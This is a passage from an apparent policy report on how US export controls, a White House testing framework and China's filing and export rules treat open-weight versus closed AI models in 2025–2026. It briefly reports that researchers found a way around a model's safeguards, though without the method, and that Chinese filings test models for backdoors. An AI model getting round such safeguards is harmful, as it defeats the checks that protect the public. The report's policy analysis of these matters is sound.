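A licence requirement for publication would also work differently from one for ordinary exports. The Bureau can approve a closed model for a company in Japan and refuse it for one in China, but a developer cannot publish a file on the open internet for Japan alone, so the Bureau would have to allow publication for every country or ban it. A ban would be much harder to defend politically and in court than a refusal to license one shipment. This is a reasonable argument against country-by-country licences for open weights, but it doesn't make the remaining control on closed weights any more effective.

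### The rescission

The Bureau announced the rescission on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the Bureau told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. The Bureau also promised to formalise the rescission in a Federal Register notice and to issue a replacement.

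An announcement of this kind changes what an agency does, but the regulation's text stays in place until the Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a rule amending it. The Federal Register's record of the original rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) links to a federal regulatory agenda entry titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". The entry shows that the agency plans to act, but it has no legal effect.

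More than a year later, the control on weights was still in the Code. The eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* contained the worldwide licence requirement for 4E091 on 8 June 2026, and the AIA exception still covered model weights on 7 August. Section 734.7 was unchanged on 13 August and had no paragraph on AI models. The Bureau had not replaced the weights control in these sections by those dates, and there is no clear evidence that it did so between August and December 2026.

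Unless the Bureau has acted since August, 4E091 remains a requirement that the government has said it will not enforce. A company that exported closed weights in reliance on the announcement would have a strong defence if a later administration tried to punish it. Because the rescission is unfinished, the government could easily revive the control by withdrawing the instruction to its officials and giving exporters a new compliance date. The June 2026 order to Anthropic, a closed developer, came while 4E091 was unenforced but not yet rescinded. Even if the government revived 4E091 in full, an open-weight developer would not need a licence to publish.

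## US measures of 2026 that reached closed models only

In 2026 the US government took two steps to control access to the most capable AI models, and neither applied to open-weight models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to let foreign nationals use two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. The legal power behind the order would have been almost useless against a published model. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. The administration chose to leave open models out of the framework, which reportedly covers only closed ones.

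### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked many requests related to cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of the report.

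Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded with an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. These letters take effect immediately, with no public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the Bureau had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Lutnick's letter was the government's first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

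The letter cited two legal provisions, and neither clearly applies. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets the Bureau require a licence if an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. But the order applied to foreigners from every country, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as unprecedented.

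The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had gone through the interagency and public-notice process that the Act requires before it identifies such a technology. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the kind of letter the department had sent did not need one.

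### Why Anthropic shut the models off for everyone

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including those employed by Anthropic. Under the EAR, a foreign national is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Anthropic could not reliably check users' status in real time, so it disabled both models for all users the same evening.

Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of the person behind each request, not just that of the account holder. A US company with a Claude subscription may have foreign employees, or it may have built Fable into a product that foreign customers use. A licence requirement for some users therefore led to all users losing access, and this took only hours because Anthropic could cut off both models centrally.

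On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order by allowing a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

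In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and more staff and compute for joint testing. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not clear which of these changes had persuaded officials.

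### The comparison with models already available

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the government had issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused its request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed nothing that other models could not find.

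Anthropic later tested that claim on several other models, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi series, and reported that these models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. If so, the order kept foreigners from using Fable for something they could also do with a Chinese model. But the tests covered only the findings in the Amazon report, so they don't show that Kimi matched the full abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic calls better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

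The dispute was partly about whether such a comparison should matter. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two grounds for controlling a model. The first is that it adds to what adversaries can already do, and the second is that it has a sensitive capability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's defence depended on the first ground. The best argument for the second is that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

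The 2025 diffusion rule was partly consistent with Anthropic's kind of argument. Its control on closed weights exempted a model if matching the best published model would have required more compute. The June order contained no such comparison. The four House members asked Lutnick whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same or similar capabilities, and whether his department had tested all models against the same standard.

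### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department treated access to the models as a "release" of controlled technology, although the weights stay on the server when customers use a model. Under the EAR, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export (a "deemed export") to that person's home country.

Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might have been trying to control: the weights, dangerous answers, and access to the running model.

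Model weights fit export law best, because whoever has them has the technology itself. But a control on Fable's weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. It would not have affected ordinary customers, who never receive the weights.

The EAR define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, so a model's answer might count if it helped someone build a controlled cyber tool. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the order named the models rather than any kind of answer, and that it did not specify which controlled items those answers would help anyone develop.

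The order restricted access, and that restriction has the weakest legal support. The Bureau said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied on these opinions for years and that they were still on the Bureau's website in June 2026. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau power over remote access to controlled technology. This suggests that the Bureau didn't already have that power.

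The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory can acquire some of a hosted model's capabilities without access to its weights, by training its own model on the hosted model's answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing it.

The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Skilled programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is imperfect because the EAR explicitly exclude object code but don't mention access to AI models. Still, it suggests that something is not a release merely because technology could be extracted from it. The critics seem to have the better argument, though a court could still defer to the government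 on national security.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to set the order aside. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left little reason for a court to rule on it. The administration has not given up the power it claimed. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew the Bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not cooperate voluntarily.

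### Why the order could hardly have worked against published weights

The government would have had a stronger legal case over Fable's weights than over access to the model, but only while the weights were private. Section 744.22 covers only items that are subject to the EAR, which published weights are not under section 734.7, so the Bureau would have had nothing for which to require a licence. (The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that section 734.7 might also have helped Anthropic, but this is hard to see, because Anthropic had never published Fable's weights.)

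If Anthropic had uploaded the weights to Hugging Face on 9 June, people in many countries could have downloaded them before the letter arrived three days later. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says open-weight models had so far avoided export restrictions because published weights are hard to contain.

The solution that ended the dispute would not have worked for an open-weight model either, because anyone running their own copy could have left out Anthropic's new classifier. The government would have had nothing to negotiate for, except perhaps safeguards on the developer's next model.

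The Commerce Department could instead have written to the large US cloud providers that might host the model, but to enforce such a letter, it would first have had to narrow the published exclusion. Even then, it could have stopped large US hosts from offering the model, but it could not have stopped foreign hosts from doing so or people from running the model on their own machines.

A foreign developer would have been even harder to control. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under the permissive MIT licence on 13 June, the day after the order, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). US law did not require a licence for Z.ai to publish the model from China or for Americans to download it.

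The order could have worked against a US developer of an open-weight model only before the developer published the weights. The Bureau would have needed to know by then that the model was dangerous, and a government testing programme could provide that kind of information.

### The June executive order and the August framework

President Trump had ordered such a programme ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order dated 2 June, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

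The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The government and the developer then choose those partners together, partly to help critical infrastructure operators fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them.

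The executive order does not mention open weights. It covers models based on their capability, so an open model could qualify as easily as a closed one. But it also says that the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. The agencies could therefore have invited developers of open models to take part, but could not have used the order to make them wait for approval before publishing.

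The framework itself exempts open models. Officials presented it to AI companies at the White House on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

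During a review, developers are supposed to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log who uses it. Officials encouraged them to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions. A developer of open-weight models could do all of this before publishing the weights, so these procedures don't explain why the framework leaves open models out. The plan to release a model to trusted partners first does suit closed models better, although Mistral released Large 4 in stages and published the weights at the end.

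Participation is voluntary, but the June order to Anthropic gave closed developers a strong reason to cooperate. OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Open developers have less to fear after publishing a model, because the Bureau can't threaten to switch it off.

### Which open models are exempt

Early reports differed on whether the exemption covered all open models or only American ones. In the Wall Street Journal, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) described an exemption for open models "made by U.S. companies". Axios mentioned no limit by country. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), written nine days later, concluded that the exemption seemed to include Chinese models too.

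The accounts can be reconciled because the Journal also reported that only makers of closed US models would be asked to submit their models. A Chinese open model would therefore be outside the framework with or without an exemption.

| Model | On the account by Ramkumar | On the account by Axios |
|---|---|---|
| US closed model with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities | Covered | Covered |
| US open-weight model | Exempt | Exempt |
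| Chinese open-weight model | Not covered, because it is not a US model | Exempt |
| Chinese closed model | Not covered, because it is not a US model | Not excluded by the definition, but unlikely to take part |

The framework therefore most likely covers no open-weight model, wherever its developer is based. The exemption makes little practical difference for Chinese models, because the framework depends on developers wanting to stay on good terms with the US government. Joseph Hoefer, who had written about the June order, told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen models, and that restrictions on Chinese models were being negotiated separately (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The exemption matters more for US companies such as Nvidia, which might otherwise have come under pressure to submit a very capable open model.

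It is less clear when a model counts as open. Every model is private before its release, so the definition must depend on the developer's plans. MacCarthy points out that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was closed, but that Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. If a model like that had state-of-the-art cyber capabilities, Meta could presumably avoid the review by announcing that it would publish the weights. A company that planned to offer a model through an API for several months and then publish the weights could argue that the model was open or that it was closed.

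The exemption may also be temporary. Officials told companies at the 4 August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. It is unclear whether the White House Accord of 29 September, a later agreement between the administration and leading AI companies, covers its signatories' open releases. Even if it does, the Accord is voluntary, so a signatory could publish weights without following it and break no law.

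### What the government has kept secret

The White House told reporters in August that it had no plans to publish the framework. The executive order requires the benchmarks to be classified but doesn't require the framework to be kept secret. Almost everything known about the exemption therefore comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Outsiders can't check the exemption's exact wording, including any definition of an open model.

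The people who spoke to Axios said the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. It was also unclear which organisations could become trusted partners and whether foreign governments would qualify.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a US policy group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another policy group, filed a freedom-of-information request for the text. The secrecy is also a practical problem for open developers, because a company deciding whether to publish its weights can't read the exemption it would rely on.

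### How the exemption came about

In July some administration officials suggested they might restrict Chinese open models. They accused Chinese laboratories of distilling American closed models and wanted to retaliate, possibly with export controls. MacCarthy describes a campaign against such restrictions, led by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. The title of a July open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", presents open models as an American strength rather than a Chinese threat.

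Nvidia publishes its own open-weight models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the week before the framework meeting. The executive order had made Bessent one of the three officials in charge of designing the framework.

MacCarthy believes the exemption resulted partly from this campaign. He thinks the campaign went too far, because opposing a ban on open models does not require exempting them from safety reviews. The timing supports his account of the campaign's influence, but there is no public record of what Huang asked for or how the officials decided.

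The administration also had its own reasons for exempting open models. The executive order commits it to avoiding burdensome regulation, and the Journal presented the exemption as part of an attempt to make AI safe without slowing innovation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to worry more about a few closed developers dominating AI than about Chinese competition. If he is right, the administration saw open models partly as a check on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and a review that delayed open models would have weakened that check.

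### What became of the curbs on Chinese models

The administration had considered several restrictions on Chinese open models. In 2025 it discussed an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breaches. This would have been the most effective of the proposals, because many businesses depend on a host to run large models, but it would not have stopped a company from running a downloaded copy on its own servers.

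The Commerce Department also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which companies may not export items subject to the EAR without a licence. A listing would not by itself have made it illegal to use Moonshot's Kimi K3, although Axios describes the measure as effectively cutting off US access to the models. The list restricts exports to the listed company, and downloading a file from that company is not an export to it. A listing would have made it harder for Moonshot to buy American technology, and it might have frightened US businesses away from Moonshot's models.

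The NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director considered a public advisory against using Chinese models. It would have been the easiest measure to introduce, and companies would have been free to ignore it.

These proposals were unresolved on 5 August, and there is no clear evidence that the administration had adopted any of them by early December. It did act to limit Chinese developers' access to chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule targeting a loophole that had let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. A week later the department added seven South-East Asian companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a data-centre company accused of helping China obtain restricted chips.

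The rule on rented chips affects Chinese developers whether or not they publish their weights, because it applies to the computing power they need for training. It could slow down Moonshot's next model, but it does not affect Kimi K3, which is already public.

In Congress, supporters of American open models proposed promoting them rather than banning their competitors. On 6 September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a bill, apparently the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, that would encourage the use of US open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it.

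## China's filing rules: control of the public service, not of the published weights

In China, a developer can publish a model's weights without filing anything with the internet regulator, but it usually has to complete a filing before offering the same model to the public as a chatbot or through an API. This is because the 2023 Interim Measures apply to generative AI services. They don't regulate the publication of weights, so they contain no exemption for open models. In October 2026, two ministries proposed export controls that would cover advanced weights leaving China but not online services. The proposal was not final in early December, but a temporary duty to register some exports already applies.

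### Whom the Interim Measures cover

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other bodies. Article 2 applies them to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities and other organisations that research, develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public. Under Article 22, a company that offers its model through a programming interface also counts as a service provider.

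The Measures set no threshold for training compute, unlike the EU and US state laws. They cover even a small public chatbot, but they do not apply to a model that a laboratory trains and keeps for research, whatever its size.

The draft rules that the CAC published for comment in April 2023 covered more than public services, according to Zou and Zhang (2025) in *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*. The draft would also have required providers to fine-tune their models within three months of discovering unlawful content. After the consultation, the drafters limited the rules to public services and dropped the deadline, but a provider that discovers illegal content must still correct the model, for example through further training.

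Providers are responsible, as producers of online content, for what their models generate. They must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and prevent many kinds of prohibited content, including incitement to subversion, obscenity and false information. They must also report users they find breaking the law and act against them, for example by suspending their accounts.

Article 17 also requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the Measures don't define. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026) lists translators, coding assistants and customer-support tools among the products that may need a filing or registration, although few people would use them for social mobilization. Sabio wrote the guide for AppInChina, which sells help with filings and so has some reason to read the duty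 broadly. But a company that relied on a narrow reading would risk having its service suspended.

### How a company files

The Measures mention only the algorithm filing, which older rules on recommendation algorithms introduced. In practice, the CAC also runs a separate filing for generative AI services, in which it examines the model, its training data and its safeguards. A public chatbot may need both filings.

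A start-up in Hangzhou that wants to offer a chatbot based on a model it trained itself would apply to the CAC office for its province. There is no single national checklist, so Sabio advises companies to ask the office for its current requirements. The start-up describes the service and its intended users, and documents the model's architecture, training methods and computing resources. It must also explain where the training data came from and keep evidence, such as contracts with data suppliers.

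The next document is a safety assessment with test results. The current technical baseline is GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services. Sabio's summary of the assessment and the standard includes these tests:

- **Prohibited and harmful answers.** The company tests for unlawful content, discrimination, and violations of privacy or intellectual property, including when users try to trick the model.
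- **Refusals.** One set of questions checks that the model refuses what it must refuse. A second set checks that it answers what it should, so a company cannot pass simply by making the model refuse anything sensitive.
- **Training data.** The company must be able to trace the data and filter out illegal or harmful material.
- **Filters and security.** The company needs a library of keywords and risk categories, and has to test the model for backdoors, hidden triggers that change its behaviour.

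The regulator can then test the chatbot through accounts the start-up provides. Sabio says a common cause of delay is that the product does not match the documents, for example because a promised filter is missing. Once the start-up has answered questions and fixed any problems, it receives a filing number, which it must display in the product. It must also reassess the model after material updates.

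A full filing can take several months. In February 2026, Beijing officials said they had cut the average time to two months and that companies in the city had filed 216 models, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). In practice, the filing process is closer to an approval than to the EU's notification requirement for models with systemic risk.

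Registration is simpler than filing. A company whose application calls a model already filed by someone else registers the application with the local CAC office. The company explains who runs the application, which model it uses and how it handles safety, but doesn't have to document the model's training from scratch.

### Who files, who registers and who does neither

| Actor | Procedure | Basis |
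|---|---|---|
| A laboratory that only publishes weights | Neither | The text covers services to the public, though no clause mentions weights |
| The same laboratory running a public chat service or API | Filing | The text and official practice |
| A Chinese company hosting someone else's open model for the public | Filing if nobody has filed the model, and probably also if its developer has | Mostly practice |
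| A company offering the public an application that calls a filed model through an interface | Registration | Official practice, since the Measures don't mention registration |

**Publishing weights.** A laboratory that only publishes weights very probably has no duty to file. Under Article 2, the rules apply only to services that generate content for the public, and a file generates nothing until somebody runs it. Article 22 covers services provided through interfaces "and other means", and one could argue that this includes uploading weights, but the argument is weak because Article 2 still requires a service that generates content.

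A laboratory that only publishes weights does not have to file, because it offers a component that others have to make work. Services that run on the user's own hardware can still fall under the filing rules. In September 2026 the CAC announced three filings for services that run on phones, including products from Honor and Xiaomi, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案* (2026). These phone makers offer a finished function. A laboratory that published its weights inside an easy-to-use consumer app might also need to file for the app.

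Most leading laboratories that publish weights also run a public service. Moonshot and DeepSeek do, and Sabio lists both among the companies with filed services. The filing covers the chatbot or API, so a company that closed its service would no longer need a filing, even if its weights stayed online.

**Hosting an open model.** *企业AI备案了吗？*, a law-firm article on Mondaq, explains that a company usually has to file if it runs an unfiled open-source model on its own servers and offers it to the public under its own name. The requirement is less clear if the developer has already filed the model. The CAC offers registration to applications that directly call a filed model "through an API or other means", and a host could argue that running a downloaded copy is one of those means. Sabio reads the rules as requiring a full filing for any open-source model that a company deploys independently.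 His reading seems more likely to prevail, because a host controls its own copy and lacks the filters on the developer's servers. But the published rules do not settle the question, so a host would be wise to ask its provincial CAC office.

A host that needs a full filing has to explain how someone else trained the model. If a Chinese company wanted to offer Mistral's Large 3 to the public, it would need Mistral's help with the training data or have to persuade the regulator to accept less evidence. Calling a Chinese model that its developer has already filed is much easier, so the filing rules reduce the commercial advantage of being able to download a model.

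Mondaq describes a company that used the API of a filed model to add a question-and-answer function to its product. The company assumed that the developer's filing was enough, but the local regulator made it complete the missing procedure. A company generally cannot use registration if the model has no Chinese filing, as is the case with most foreign models.

A company needs neither procedure if only its employees use the model, whether it calls an API or runs downloaded weights. A Chinese bank could therefore run Kimi K3 on its own servers for its staff without filing, but it would have to reconsider whether it needs to file if it let customers use the system.

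A company that fine-tunes a filed model may need a full filing instead of a registration. Writing prompts for the model, or giving it company documents to consult, usually leaves the application eligible for registration. Sabio says a company that changes the weights needs a full filing. Mondaq is more cautious, noting that the public rules do not specify how much fine-tuning is too much. It considers whether the weights have changed, whether the model's capabilities have changed substantially, and whether the company now controls the model independently. For a similar question, the EU sets a threshold of one third of the original training compute.

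### The totals and the 2026 enforcement campaign

Companies had completed 1,245 filings and 955 registrations by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) lists 796 filings and 481 registrations at the end of February. Filings therefore rose by 449 in eight months, slightly more than the 446 MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports for all of 2025. Registrations nearly doubled, which suggests that many of the new products are built on models other companies had already filed.

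These totals cover services and applications. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that they do not show how many models or companies there are. A model that a laboratory only uploads to a repository would not be counted.

Enforcement probably contributed to the increase. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against abuses of AI applications and made missing filings and registrations a priority of its first phase. Mondaq reports that regulators acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products in that phase. This figure includes other violations, so it doesn't show how many products lacked a filing.

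The penalties also apply to services. Under Article 21, where other laws do not set a penalty, regulators can warn a provider, order it to correct the problem, and suspend the service if it refuses or the violation is serious. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the CAC have other agencies take technical measures against it, which could include blocking access. Regulators could use these powers to shut down a Chinese host's chatbot, but not to take the weights back from anyone who had downloaded them.

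### How content rules affect published weights

The Interim Measures can still influence an open model, because the developer usually also wants to offer it in China. Some of the safeguards a developer prepares for a filing are in the model itself. Removing prohibited material from the training data leaves the model with less information about those subjects, and training the model to refuse certain questions builds the refusals into the weights. Other safeguards, such as keyword filters and account bans, are in the software around the model and stay on the developer's servers.

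Someone in Brazil who runs the published model at home may therefore find that it avoids a topic that is sensitive in China, although the Measures do not apply to them. They would not encounter the keyword filter that users of the Chinese chatbot do.

The Measures don't require the published model to be the same as the one in the service. A developer could train one version for its Chinese chatbot and publish another with fewer restrictions. Releasing a single version avoids extra training and testing, but developers may choose differently for different models. A Chinese company that removed the refusals from a published model and offered the result to the public would probably need a new filing. Sabio says a material change to a model's safety layer is likely to require one.

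Labelling works differently because the software around the model can add the labels. Since 1 September 2025, online services in China have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. A person who runs downloaded weights privately can leave out the labelling software.

### What Chinese laws and drafts say about open source

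China regulates generative AI mainly through the Interim Measures and other administrative rules, although the government put a general AI law on its legislative plan in June 2023. Zou and Zhang note that the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, an influential state think tank, published a model law that August. Scholars working on such drafts have since proposed reducing the liability of developers who release AI as free and open source. These proposals have no legal force, but they are closer to the EU's approach than anything in the Interim Measures because they would create an explicit exemption.

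A national standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024. In a passage that Zou and Zhang quote, the framework warns that a model without robust security mechanisms may produce illegal or damaging information when a user enters harmful content. This is a particular concern for open models. The framework is guidance and does not require permission to publish weights.

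China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. According to Mondaq's review of that year, the article supports the development of AI and emphasises ethics, risk monitoring and safety. It sets out general policy rather than a rule for published weights.

China had no rule specifically limiting the publication of weights when the government began to consider one in 2026. In July, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. The report did not say whether or when limits would take effect, and two of its sources said they might apply only to future models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* argues that the government already had the power to restrict open releases, so the lack of restrictions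 suggested that officials did not yet consider the risks serious enough.

### The October 2026 export proposal

On 16 October, in Announcement No. 48 (2026), the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. Exporters need a licence for restricted technology and cannot export prohibited technology. The consultation ended on 15 November. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), an article published by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer on 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal.

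The draft covers the core technology of large models, including weights, source code and training methods. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a model could be covered if its training took at least 10^26 FLOP, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it meets the draft's criteria for a world-leading model.

The choice of test matters for Kimi K3. Its training compute is very probably below 10^26 FLOP, but the second test would cover it because it has 2.8 trillion total parameters. Counting total parameters brings in mixture-of-experts models that a compute threshold misses. Outsiders can also check a parameter count more easily than training compute.

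The draft could cover smaller open models, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, only if they met one of the other tests. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the third test as a global top-ten ranking on relevant leaderboards. A model could therefore enter or leave the category because of what its competitors release.

Accounts of the draft disagree about the role of training data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* presents the size and ranking tests as applying to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or economic stability. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats training on important data as a separate ground for restriction. The firm's account is more plausible because it examines the entries one by one and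 notes that the exceptions for important data do not exempt a model from the capability tests. The draft would also prohibit exports of models that are trained on "core data", a more sensitive category, and offered as services.

The draft controls would not cover technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so the weights of Kimi K3 could keep circulating. For new releases of restricted AI technology, the Ministry of Commerce proposes an automatic licence. According to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the developer could proceed as soon as it had registered.

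A developer who publishes weights normally needs no licence under US export rules. China's proposed licence would be easy to obtain, but the ministry would know about a restricted model before its release. The ministry could also make the licence harder to get later, because open releases would already be under control. Thorbecke similarly concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not stopping open releases for now but is making clear that it could.

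The automatic licence would presumably not cover prohibited technology, which cannot be licensed for export. An AI system for generating and disguising malicious code could be prohibited if it met the draft's technical thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure or core government systems. Its developer would then have to keep the weights in China or remove the capability before publishing them.

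China's Commerce Ministry said in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) that a company would not be exporting a restricted model's technology by letting foreigners use the model through an API, website or app. Installing the model on a customer's servers abroad would be an export. The Interim Measures, by contrast, regulate a public API in China but not the publication of weights. The ministry's position also differs from the US order to Anthropic in June, which treated foreigners' access to a hosted model as an export.

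**The temporary registration duty.** Since 16 October, the announcement has required companies to register with the Ministry of Commerce before certain exports of the listed technologies, including when they license Chinese technology for use abroad. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It is separate from the CAC's registration procedure for applications that call a filed model.

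It is unclear whether a developer must register before publishing the weights of a listed model. A permissive licence such as MIT allows people abroad to use the weights, so publication seems to fit the wording of the rule. But the ministry asks for the recipient, destination and expected value of the export, which a developer cannot know when it uploads a file that anyone can download for free. The exclusion for public technology does not settle the question, because it covers technology that is already public. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the scope of both the listed technologies and the activities that companies must register is unsettled. In answers to the press reprinted by ITHome (2026), the ministry left exporters to judge whether a technology is on the list. A careful developer would ask the ministry before publishing.

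Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest Qwen flagship without the weights.

The export proposal may explain only part of this. Z.ai carried out security reviews before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the announcement, and Alibaba had already kept a leading model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons. But the proposal gives developers another reason to keep their most capable models closed. They could still sell access abroad without an export licence, but they would need one to publish the weights of a restricted model, even if the ministry granted it automatically.

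## Whether exempting open models invites substitution

Restrictions on closed models would achieve less if open models took their place. Users could switch to open models, developers could publish weights to escape a legal duty, and open developers could advance the technical frontier while the restrictions hold closed developers back. The use of open models grew very quickly in 2026, but most of that growth probably had little to do with restrictions on closed models. There is no clear evidence that any company has published weights to avoid regulation. Whether open developers would take over the frontier depends on how long the restrictions last and how well open developers can progress without a closed leader to follow.

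### Users who switch to open models

A restriction that exempts open models can push users towards them only if it deprives users of a closed model they would otherwise have. A pause in training does this only once the next model is late, while an order that cuts off a released model does it immediately. The best test so far is the June 2026 export order against Anthropic, which left users without Claude Fable 5 for 18 days.

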